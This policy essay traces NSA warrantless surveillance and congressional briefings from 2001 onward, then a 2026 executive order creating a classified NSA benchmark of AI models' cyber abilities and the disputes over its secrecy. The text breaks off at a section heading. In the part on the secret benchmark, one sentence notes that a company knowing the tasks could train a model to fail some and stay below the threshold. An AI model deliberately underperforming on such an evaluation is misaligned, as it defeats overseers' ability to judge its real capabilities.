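On 4 October 2001 Bush authorised the NSA to collect the content and metadata of telephone calls and internet messages without a court order. Metadata is the record of who contacted whom, when and for how long. The NSA could take content if it had probable cause to believe that one party was in Afghanistan or was involved in terrorism. The conditions for metadata were much looser, and the agency collected it in bulk.

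Analysts used the metadata for contact chaining. They started with a suspect's number, listed every number in contact with it, and then listed the contacts of those numbers. If each number had 100 contacts, for example, the second step would reach about 10,000 people, nearly all of whom had never dealt with the suspect. The NSA collected content more narrowly. By January 2007 it had targeted about 37,664 telephone numbers and email addresses, 8% of them belonging to targets in the United States.

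The existing legal process was too slow for the NSA. An ordinary FISA order took four to six weeks, and even the emergency procedure took a day or more. In September 2001 the House intelligence committee asked the NSA to help draft an amendment to the act. The NSA's top lawyer wrote to the White House about the idea, but the agency's inspector general found no reply and could not establish why the effort ended. Anecdotal evidence suggested that officials feared a public debate would expose their methods, the same concern that had stopped the 1948 bill on the telegraph companies.

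Bush relied on his constitutional powers as commander in chief instead. David Addington, Vice President Dick Cheney's lawyer, drafted the authorisation, and Attorney General John Ashcroft approved its legality on the day he first learned of the programme. For the first year and a half, John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel who knew about it, and even his superior did not know. Yoo argued that FISA could not restrict the president in wartime, but he did not mention a clause in the act that allows 15 days of surveillance without a warrant after Congress declares war. Colleagues who later read his memoranda thought the clause showed that Congress had meant the act to apply in wartime.

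The president renewed the authorisation about every 45 days, each time with a new assessment of the terrorist threat. The staff who wrote the later assessments called them the "scary memos" and understood that the programme would probably continue whenever they identified a threat.

### The companies

Most international calls passed through a few switches that private companies owned. The NSA inspector general's draft identifies the companies only by letter. Companies A, B and C gave the agency access to about 81% of the calls entering and leaving the country. The NSA told the companies that taking part was voluntary. Between October 2001 and December 2006, it sent them 147 letters requesting help. The early letters stated that the president had authorised the work with the attorney general's legal concurrence.

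Some companies declined to help the NSA or wanted more legal assurance. Company E's general counsel decided against helping with call records, and Company F stayed out because it feared lawsuits. When Company G's general counsel wanted to consult an outside law firm, the NSA dropped its request because it thought another disclosure was too risky. In 2003 Company C asked for a written opinion from Attorney General John Ashcroft and an order to comply. Ashcroft sent a letter that called the request lawful and directed the company to comply.

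### Inside the briefings

Nancy Pelosi, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wrote to the NSA on 11 October 2001 with concerns about the president's authority to conduct wiretapping. Two weeks later General Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, and White House officials briefed her and the three other leaders of the two intelligence committees, Porter Goss, Bob Graham and Richard Shelby, on the warrantless surveillance programme, which had by then been running for nearly three weeks.

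Hayden said he had pressed for these briefings, and the White House agreed after some hesitation. He needed its permission to tell each member of Congress, and also to tell the NSA's own inspector general, who learned of the programme only in August 2002.

The NSA counted 17 briefings for members of Congress and their staff before the press revealed the programme in December 2005. emptywheel's *FISA and the Warrantless Wiretap Briefings* (2008), a blogger's analysis of the official list, found that officials usually briefed the heads of the intelligence committees and left out the party leaders. The entire Gang of Eight met for a briefing only once, on 10 March 2004. Outside that group, officials briefed Daniel Inouye and Ted Stevens, who led the Senate subcommittee on defence spending, and Tom DeLay, the House majority leader. Combining the list with the inspectors general's account gives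 a total of fifteen legislators briefed in four years.

The legal basis for briefing so few legislators was doubtful. The rule that permits notifying only eight members applies to covert actions, and intercepting messages to gather intelligence is not obviously a covert action. According to emptywheel, Arlen Specter, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, argued that officials had broken even that rule by briefing only the committee heads.

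The members attended the briefings alone. Security rules required any notes to stay in a secure room, and Talking Points Memo reported that Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, could not discuss what he had heard with his staff or other senators on the committee. After a briefing on 17 July 2003, he wrote Cheney a handwritten letter. Media Matters (2006), a group that monitors the press, quoted his complaint that he was neither a technician nor an attorney and could not consult staff or counsel on his own. OODA Loop's *Democrats Say They Never OK'd Wiretapping* quotes him as saying he therefore felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the activities.

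Rockefeller also warned that the programme seemed to involve data mining, which the Senate was then moving to ban. He could not tell the senators debating the ban what he had just learned. The journalist James Risen found no evidence that Cheney ever replied, according to a passage of his book *State of War* reproduced by the digital rights group EFF.

### The dispute of March 2004

Yoo left the Justice Department in 2003, and two other lawyers, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, gained access to the programme. They concluded that Yoo's memoranda described some of its activities inaccurately and therefore could not justify them. According to the NSA inspector general's draft, they objected mainly to the bulk collection of internet metadata. NSA lawyers believed that the agency did not "acquire" a communication until an analyst selected it. The Justice Department disagreed, but it found the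 other three kinds of collection legally supportable.

Ashcroft accepted his lawyers' concerns on 4 March 2004 and fell seriously ill the same day. His deputy, James Comey, became acting attorney general and refused to approve the renewal due on 11 March. On the afternoon of 10 March, Cheney and other officials called the Gang of Eight to the White House to tell them of the impasse. They invited nobody from the Justice Department, so the legislators heard about the legal objections only from officials who rejected those objections.

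Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, said the legislators at the meeting had agreed that the programme should continue, but Pelosi, Rockefeller and Tom Daschle, the Senate minority leader, disputed this. Pelosi said she had dissented, though her spokesman did not deny that most of those present supported continuing it. The inspectors general did not interview the legislators because they considered this outside the scope of their review.

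That evening Gonzales and the president's chief of staff went to Ashcroft's hospital room to get his signature. Ashcroft refused and pointed out that Comey was now the attorney general. The next morning Bush renewed the programme anyway, and Gonzales certified its legality. Hayden decided that the NSA would carry on without the Justice Department's approval. The first of his three reasons was that the members of Congress he had briefed the day before supported it. The NSA's letters to the companies on 12 March cited the White House counsel's approval, where earlier letters had cited the attorney general's.

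Comey, Goldsmith and Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, drafted letters of resignation. Bush met Comey and Mueller on 12 March and told Mueller to work with Comey on the legal problems. On 17 March Bush decided to drop the activities that the department could not support. The NSA stopped collecting internet metadata in bulk on 26 March. In July a judge of the FISA court allowed the collection to resume under an order that specified the data links and limited who could see the results.

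The officials who changed the president's mind had read the legal opinions, knew what the NSA was doing and could embarrass him by resigning. The eight legislators lacked that information and could protest publicly only by disclosing the secret.

### After the press disclosure

The New York Times revealed part of the programme on 16 December 2005, after holding the story for about a year. Bush confirmed it the next day. Rockefeller released his letter, and Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman of Rockefeller's committee, answered that senators have real power over the executive. Roberts said that "feigning helplessness" was not one of a senator's tools (Washington Times, 2005).

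The number of legislators briefed then grew quickly. USA Today's *Congress told 30 times about NSA programs* (2006) reported that half of the 30 briefings on a declassified list took place in the five months after the disclosure. Officials had told only some members of the two intelligence committees until 17 May 2006, when they first briefed both committees in full, the day before Hayden's confirmation hearing to lead the CIA. Republican strategists also saw an advantage in briefing members, because once members know, "they are obligated to be quiet," as a senior Republican aide said in Democracy Now!'s *Bush Admin To Brief Lawmakers on NSA* (2006).

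Some members were open to the programme after the wider briefings. The Alabama Democrat Bud Cramer told the Associated Press after a four-hour session in February that it might be valuable and that his thinking had changed "tremendously", though he still did not know whether it was legal (quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *Congressional Reaction to NSA Briefing*). But members could not tell how much officials were leaving out. "You never know what you don't know," said Senator Evan Bayh, whom officials first briefed in May 2006.

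Disclosure also changed the programme's legal footing. One company no longer wanted to hand over telephone metadata without a court order, and in May 2006 the FISA court issued one. By January 2007 the court had authorised all the remaining collection, and Bush let his own authorisation lapse the next month. The orders reduced the number of foreign telephone numbers and email addresses under surveillance from 11,000 to 3,000. After the open debate that officials had avoided in 2001, Congress changed the law in 2007 and 2008. The inspectors general judged that the 2008 act allowed even broader interception of international communications than the part of the programme Bush had acknowledged.

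Documents took longer to obtain than briefings. In August 2007 the Office of the Vice President (2007) answered a Senate subpoena with a list of the dates of the authorisations and ten Justice Department memoranda, and asked for more time.

### Immunity for the companies

Customers had filed dozens of lawsuits against telephone companies. In January 2006, a month after the press disclosure, Companies A, B and C received the kind of written certification that already protected companies from such suits by law, according to the NSA inspector general's draft. Before then, they had mostly relied on letters from the NSA.

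Supporters of immunity argued that the companies had trusted the government's word in an emergency, and that no company would help in the next one if it faced ruinous damages. Opponents answered that large companies have lawyers to advise them, and that a lawsuit was the most likely way to get a court to rule on the programme. The House resisted immunity for months in 2008. Rockefeller, who by then chaired the Senate intelligence committee, supported it despite the letter he had written in 2003. Jane Harman, who had attended the March 2004 meeting, opposed it unless the administration disclosed what had happened.

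The FISA Amendments Act, which Bush signed on 10 July 2008, required courts to dismiss a lawsuit against a company that had assisted the surveillance if the attorney general certified that the company had acted on a written request. The request had to come from the attorney general or the head of an intelligence agency and state that the president had authorised the surveillance and that it was lawful. The act did not specify who had to have judged the surveillance lawful, so even letters citing only the White House counsel could qualify. A judge could check whether substantial evidence supported the certification, but did not decide whether the surveillance had been legal. A federal court dismissed the suits in 2009, an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to review it.

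The same act ordered the inspectors general's report, which appeared a year later, so Congress had ended the lawsuits before it received the official account of what the companies had helped to do. The government released a redacted copy of the classified version (Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community, 2009) to the public in April 2015, after the New York Times sued for it.

### The Qwest claim

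Joseph Nacchio, the former chief executive of the telephone company Qwest, claimed that the NSA had punished Qwest for refusing to hand over customer records. According to ABA Journal's *US Had Spy Program Before Sept. 11, Ex-CEO Says*, he said that the agency asked for the records almost seven months before the September 11 attacks, that he refused because he thought the request was illegal, and that Qwest then lost contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2007 a jury convicted him of insider trading for selling shares while he knew of bad news that investors did not. He maintained that he had been optimistic because he expected Qwest to win secret government contracts.

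The jury never heard this defence. Earlier filings indicate the trial judge considered it irrelevant, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2009. CBS News' *Was Qwest Punished For Not Spying?* reported that the NSA awarded work to other companies in July 2001, which fits Nacchio's story but does not prove it, because companies lose contracts for many reasons. *Govt. Account Contradicts Nacchio's NSA Allegations* (Henson, 2007) reported that the government contradicted him in a filing the court unsealed in October 2007. Boulder Weekly's *Nacchio's trial, defense and conviction* expressed doubt that the contracts were large enough to explain his optimism about the company's finances.

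emptywheel's *Update on the Government's Response to Nacchio* (2007) separated the two parts of his story. The filings left it unclear whether the refusal had cost Qwest the contract, but the blogger saw no dispute that the NSA had asked for something Qwest judged illegal. Heavy redactions prevent outsiders from settling the matter. Nacchio also had a strong personal interest in his version, while the government had one in denying it. The claim is therefore poor evidence that the NSA retaliated. It does show how hard it would be to prove retaliation when the request, the refusal and the contract are all secret.

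### Whether the briefings were a check

Defenders of the briefings can reasonably argue that the system worked about as well as anyone could expect in wartime. Leaders of both parties learned of the programme within weeks and heard about it repeatedly. Hayden said that none of them ever suggested stopping it, and The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A 'CYA'* quoted Cheney as later insisting that everybody in the room "signed up to it". No evidence shows that the legislators leaked, and Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, later said that he had tipped off the New York Times. The NSA's inspector general found no intentional misuse of the programme, in contrast to the political spying of the 1960s, and Congress eventually authorised much of what the president had done.

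Rockefeller replied that officials had never given members an opportunity to approve or disapprove. Roberts was right that a senator can hold up nominations, fight over funding or speak on the floor under the Constitution's protection. But a senator who held up a nomination could not have explained why, and one who fought over funding would have needed the votes of colleagues who did not know the programme existed. Hayden's first reason for continuing in March 2004 is the most damaging fact for the defenders. Legislators who had no power to approve the programme gave him that reason on the same day that the acting attorney general was refusing to approve it.

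Secrecy also weakened the programme. The CIA's inspector general heard that too few working-level officers had access for the material to be fully used. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the programme had generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work. He also blamed the tight limits on access for the department's failure to review the programme's legality properly at the start. NSA lawyers could not read Yoo's opinion, although Addington once read a few paragraphs of it to their general counsel by telephone. A senator without any lawyer had little chance of assessing the programme if the government's own lawyers could not.

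### What a notice must let its recipients do

To act as a check, legislators need to hear about a programme before the decision, or soon enough to change it, and they need to hear from officials who disagree. The Gang of Eight met in the late afternoon of 10 March 2004, the day before the authorisation expired. Nobody invited Comey, who could have explained his objection in a few minutes.

Legislators also need expert help. A cleared lawyer would probably have asked about the missing wartime clause, as Yoo's successors did, and a cleared engineer could have explained how much data bulk collection involved. A legislator told only that AI had doubled the speed of a company's research would need similar help to ask how the company measured the speedup and what it left out.

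An agreed written record would have prevented the later argument over who had consented and made it harder for officials to treat silence as approval. Briefed legislators also need somewhere to take an objection. At the least, a member should be able to tell the rest of the intelligence committee and ask for a vote in closed session. The committee could then demand documents, call the dissenting officials to testify or refuse to fund the work without revealing anything to the public.

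## The 2026 order giving the NSA a classified review of AI models

The NSA's review of AI models began with a public order, unlike the surveillance programmes of 1945 and 2001, which stayed secret until investigators or reporters exposed them. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of what officials have done under it since then is secret.

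### Earlier reporting and testing

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to require companies to report to the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. No known model had used that many at the time. Companies had to describe the training, explain how they protected the model's weights and hand over the results of their safety tests. In 2024 the department proposed collecting the reports every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

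The companies reported only to the executive branch and had no duty to tell Congress. But their duty to report began with training, so it applied even to a model that a company never meant to release.

Biden's order also led to the office that later became CAISI. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test their major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other leading developers. On 5 May 2026 Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to similar testing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

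Within a week, the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website. Neither the department nor the White House immediately responded to questions about it, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The Wall Street Journal later reported that White House officials had told CAISI to take the page down while they completed the new order (also published by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*).

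### What section 3 of the order provides

Section 3 gave the treasury, defence and homeland security secretaries 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the review. The defence secretary was to act through the NSA, and the homeland security secretary through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks. They had to consult several others, including the National Cyber Director, a White House official who coordinates cyber policy, and the Commerce Department's standards institute, which houses CAISI, though the order does not mention CAISI.

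Clause (a) requires officials to develop a classified benchmarking process, a set of tasks on which they score models, to assess "advanced cyber capabilities" such as finding and exploiting software flaws. They must also choose the score at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Defense Department. Nobody from the Commerce Department is on that list. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn its own model's score.

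Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes new technology, objected in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He is right about any model the NSA can obtain, such as one already on sale. But the NSA can't score a model it has never seen, and the order gives it no power to demand one.

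Clause (b) requires a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model "under development" qualifies as a covered model. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners, on agreed terms for confidentiality, security and use. It can work with the government to choose those partners, which are outside organisations that get the model early so they can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

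The 30 days end when the first outside partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Less than two weeks before signing this order, Trump postponed signing a similar one because he feared it could cost the United States its lead, O'Brien of the Associated Press reported. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, welcomed the shorter period because companies could comply without delaying their releases. The Congressional Research Service raised the concern that the review might be too short to find the risks.

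Under clause (c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model, so a company can formally ignore the whole arrangement. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, companies probably would not feel free to refuse, since doing so could harm their reputation and attract scrutiny from security officials. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, which gave other companies a reason to stay on good terms with the government.

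The order provides no new money. Unlike the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, it does not require reports to Congress, so a committee would have to ask for them.

### Hacking ability and the speed of research

The order concerns what a model can do to computer systems. It contains no request for companies to report how much of their research their models do, or how fast that research is going.

The two subjects overlap, because a model that is good at finding flaws in software is usually good at writing software, which is a large part of AI research. The NSA could reasonably infer from a high score that the model would also be useful to its developer's researchers. But the benchmark would not distinguish between two companies with equally capable models, one running thousands of copies on research all day and the other hardly using them. Thirty days with a single model would not give the NSA the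 internal data and staff interviews that METR used at Anthropic.

A company could still volunteer such figures. Its staff will meet NSA officials in confidence to discuss an unreleased model, and the officials may well ask how the company uses it. The nondisclosure terms that protect the model could also cover the answer. Companies could therefore use the review to disclose AI-driven acceleration only to the executive branch, although the order was not designed for that. No public evidence shows that any company has done so.

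### CAISI stops publishing

Until June 2026, CAISI published assessments of AI models' abilities, so outsiders could read some of what the government learned from testing them. The Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported that in the week after the order was signed, administration officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop while they carried out the order. Some officials resented this because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and OpenAI urged the administration to preserve CAISI's power. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together.

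CAISI continued testing models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credited it with some of the best technical staff in Washington, but pointed out that nobody in the federal government or the companies is legally obliged to listen to them. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. OpenAI and Anthropic listed several weaknesses that the British institute had found, and none from CAISI, in the documents they published with their summer models. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, called CAISI a "bit player".

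By November the center's independence was also in doubt. Its staff were informally reporting to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story carried by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026). Another version of the story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In September Trump had ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

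The argument for disclosing AI acceleration to the executive branch rather than to no one relied partly on independent civilian testers. If the testers report to the White House and publish nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether the testers disagree with the security agencies.

### The framework that companies saw

On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework had been complete by the deadline, and that other companies besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were involved. Those three had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official gave no details of the contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026).

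The next day White House staff went through the framework with companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini (2026) described the document as the current draft. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. Axios, in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), cited three people familiar with the discussions who said the White House did not plan to publish the framework and would give the details only to participants.

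What the public knows about the contents comes mostly from unnamed people who attended or heard about the briefings:

- The framework covers only closed-source models, which a company keeps under its own control, and only those with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art", and Nolan's source said the same of the risk.
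- Companies should submit versions as close to launch as possible, not early ones.
- Officials from several agencies conduct the review.
- The government holds the model in a high-security environment and logs access in detail, and "employees would be limited from accessing models".

Nolan took that last phrase to mean that a company's own staff might have to limit their use of a model while officials examine it, which would restrict internal deployment for up to a month. But it could as easily refer to government employees, since it appears among rules for handling models in government hands. Nobody can settle the question without the text.

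Leaving out open models, which anyone can download and run, has an obvious justification, since their developers give up control of them on release. But Nolan pointed out that this also excludes the Chinese models that worry Washington most, from companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Some American companies that build open models feared that customers would prefer products with apparent government approval.

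### The lawsuit and the thirty records

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that sues over what it considers abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. Protect Democracy (2026) told the court that the National Cyber Director's office replied ten days later, saying it would need more than 20 days because it lacked the resources to search faster. On 1 September the group sued that office, the White House science office and the Commerce and Treasury departments. Its complaint described a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Berg, 2026, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*).

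In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argued on the group's behalf that the executive was choosing which companies could release their products and which customers could have them early, without legislation or congressional oversight. The claim about choosing which companies could release products goes beyond the order, which gives officials no power to block a release. A White House spokesperson responded that the fact that material is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", as quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

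Five days later the two sides agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the government answered it by withholding everything it had found, 30 records with 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from a small site that tracks AI disputes, summarised the government's index of them. The refusal itself also appears in The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The index describes three sets of records:

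- a seven-page document with the title "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order from 24 May, which the government cited as the record on its legal authority;
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, dated from 25 June to 17 September, which identify trusted partners with clearance for early access to a covered model.

The index is the best evidence outsiders have that the review is in use. Officials were clearing partners for at least one covered model by 25 June, about five weeks before they finished the framework. They drew up the partner lists from confidential customer lists that AI companies had already submitted to the National Cyber Director's office.

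The government's grounds for withholding the framework fit poorly with the spokesperson's remark. Among other grounds, it cited the exemption for classified information and claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security. Officials may have classified part of the document from the start, or all of it later. Either way, they maintained that they could not release any of its seven pages. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by early November.

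A congressional committee is in a better position than Protect Democracy, since these exemptions do not apply to Congress. The index also lists the title, date and length of the document members would need to request.

Public attention had meanwhile moved to the voluntary accord that Trump signed with six companies on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's lawyers saw it as a turn from government review towards self-policing. Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set deadlines for the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) does not mention the June framework, which the White House appears to have neither published nor withdrawn by the time of that meeting.

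### The case for a secret benchmark

Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, criticised the order but acknowledged the main reason for classifying the test, which is that foreign hackers who had it could work out which attacks the American government can and can't detect. Secrecy also makes the test harder to cheat, because a company that knew the tasks and the passing score could train a model to fail a few tasks and stay just below that score.

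In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) objected to how little outsiders could check. The order does not provide for an unclassified summary to Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. By contrast, agencies that approve medicines or set vehicle safety rules publish criteria, invite comments and keep records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. Hickok also predicted that freedom-of-information requests would fail, as Protect Democracy's did.

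The choice of the NSA as judge also troubled her, because the agency's mission and culture depend on secrecy. The NSA may also want the models for itself. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. If so, the NSA has mixed motives when it rates them. It might label a model dangerous to get early access, or go easy on a company whose help it needs. There is no evidence that the NSA has done either, but nobody outside can compare its ratings with the scores.

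Critics who disagree about regulation have all objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, wrote that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, predicted "something far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy and called the arrangement a de facto licensing regime that officials were devising behind closed doors. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bill on oversight of advanced AI, wanted a civilian agency in charge "where it can be seen and questioned".

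Security is a convincing reason to keep the test questions secret, and probably the exact threshold. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the definition of "state-of-the-art" or the number of models officials have reviewed, since neither would help a hacker. The names of trusted partners are an intermediate case, because a published list would show thieves which organisations hold a powerful hacking tool. The Congressional Research Service noted that the review also creates a security risk, because it concentrates details about models and their weaknesses in federal systems that spies may target.

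The argument is weaker still for figures on the speed of research, which contain no exploits.

### Undisclosed models

Some of the president's allies thought the order reached too few models. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, praised it but warned of a loophole. The 30 days of access are counted back from the date a company plans to release a model to partners, and a model kept for the company's own staff has no such date. The order lets companies ask about models under development, but it leaves unclear at what stage they should ask and whether they would have to let officials test the model.

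Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March, lets its researchers use it, and gives it to trusted partners on 1 July. Under the 30-day rule, the government first gets access around 1 June, after the researchers have used the model for three months. If AI has doubled the pace of the company's research, as METR estimated for Anthropic, the company made as much progress in those three months as it previously would have in six. The leaked preference for versions close to launch makes this delay more likely by discouraging the company from submitting the model in March.

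The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* estimated that undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public frontier in early 2026. It expected that gap to widen as companies give their strongest models to selected customers first. It also said that the government knows almost nothing about Safe Superintelligence, led by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, because the company has never released a model.

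The institute worried mainly about security. A foreign state could steal an undisclosed model and attack American networks with better tools than their defenders have. An employee could also misuse one. The institute stressed its own finding that more than half the researchers at leading companies are foreign nationals, though nationality is poor evidence that any particular person would misuse a model. Controls on a released model also do little if the same employees can use its unreleased successor.

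The institute recognised that companies use their best undisclosed models to speed up AI research itself, and cited Anthropic's figure that AI writes more than 80% of its code. It offered the administration three options:

| Option | What a company would provide | Who would receive it | Voluntary or required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the existing framework | Access to a model as soon as it equals or beats the company's best on the classified benchmark | The offices that run the framework, such as the NSA, Treasury and CISA | Voluntary |
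| Require access | New covered models, or models likely to qualify, at the same point | The NSA, Treasury and other agencies | Required by the president |
| Require or invite regular reports | For example monthly, the abilities of its best undisclosed models, with benchmark scores, the computing power devoted to using them, and security weaknesses | The NSA, Treasury, CAISI and other offices | Either |

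The first option would be quickest because officials could adopt it by interpreting words already in the order. It would also reverse the preference for nearly finished versions. The second is firmer, but the institute did not name a law that would allow the president to demand the models. Biden had used the Defense Production Act for his reporting requirement, which covered information but not access to models.

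The third option comes closest to revealing acceleration. If a company reported every month that it was using more computing power for undisclosed models and that their scores were climbing faster, an analyst could notice the change. The reports still would not show how much of the improvement came from AI doing the research. The institute's list ends with "other relevant metrics", so officials could add that question.

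All three options use the cyber benchmark to decide when a company must disclose a model. A new model that was much better at designing experiments but no better at hacking could therefore go unreported. The institute wanted similar tests for other dangers, giving biological weapons as its example, but did not suggest one for AI research.

None of the options includes Congress or the public. Each would make disclosure to the executive branch alone routine, and under the third it would happen every month. The third would also be the easiest to extend to legislators, because officials could send the same report to the intelligence committees without giving anyone access to a model. The institute did not propose sending it to them.

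## Favours and pressure between AI companies and the security agencies

Executive Order 14409 lets a company refuse to show its models to the NSA, but the executive branch can still reward cooperation and punish refusal. Between March and June 2026 it blacklisted Anthropic, negotiated a classified contract with the company, and forced it to withdraw its newest models from every customer. Much of this happened in public, so outsiders can see more of the bargaining than usual.

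### What each side can offer

Security patronage is an exchange between AI companies and the government, though they rarely describe it that way. A company can offer early access to its models, versions adapted for secret work, its engineers' time and information about its research. It can also keep quiet about how an agency uses its models. The executive branch can grant or withhold contracts, protection from spies, energy, chips, security clearances and legal relief, and it has some powers it can use only to punish companies.

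The companies requested several of these favours openly in March 2025, when the White House invited advice on its AI Action Plan. Anthropic asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027 (roughly the output of 50 large nuclear reactors), quicker security clearances for industry staff, and classified channels between AI companies and the intelligence agencies. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would exempt participating companies from state AI laws, and suggested that the government and industry build custom models for national security.

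Much of this cooperation is sensible, because a company can hardly defend itself against a foreign intelligence service if no one is allowed to tell it what that service is doing. But officials who use a classified channel to warn a company can also use it to ask how fast its research is going, and legislators are not automatically included in those exchanges.

The terms each side can get depend largely on whether it has other options. In 2026 the Pentagon and the NSA had different alternatives to Anthropic, and they treated the company very differently.

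### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

By early 2026 the armed forces were running Anthropic's Claude models on classified systems. They reportedly used Claude in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to the Romanian daily Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The Pentagon then demanded the right to put Claude to "any lawful use". Anthropic wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

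A ban on mass surveillance matters even when officials promise to obey the law, because American agencies can lawfully buy location records and other personal data from brokers, and a capable model could combine them into files on millions of people. Pentagon officials argued that they needed maximum flexibility. They also had a democratic argument, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company.

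In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum, threatening to blacklist the company and to use the Defense Production Act against it (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, Associated Press). The threats contradict each other, because compelling a company to supply a product implies that the country cannot do without it, while blacklisting the company implies that the product is dangerous.

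Anthropic refused, and in March the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk", a label it normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the government used two separate statutes. The designations allowed the government to forbid contractors and subcontractors from using Anthropic's products, so the company could lose business with firms outside the dispute. Anthropic put its losses at billions of dollars, a figure no court has tested.

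The armed forces did not stop using Claude immediately. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), CNBC reported that they used it to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. Officials may have had no replacement ready, but the continued use casts some doubt on the claim that the software was too risky to keep.

### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon and seemed to accept at least some terms that Anthropic had rejected. The Information reported that current and former employees criticised the deal on social media, and that many people uninstalled the ChatGPT app the following weekend.

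On the Monday night, OpenAI announced a revised contract that barred using its models for domestic surveillance through commercially obtained data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would not use the company's services.

Staff and customers won a limit on surveillance within days, but only because they knew about the contract. If OpenAI had signed a classified agreement with the same terms, its customers and all but a few of its employees would not have known to protest.

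The promise about the NSA was less durable than the ban on surveillance through bought data, because it left OpenAI free to reach a separate agreement with the agency. By May, intelligence officials were hoping for one. That month the Pentagon also announced deals with several of the largest technology companies, which accepted "any lawful use" on its classified networks. Having several willing suppliers put the Pentagon in a much stronger position against Anthropic.

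### The NSA keeps Mythos

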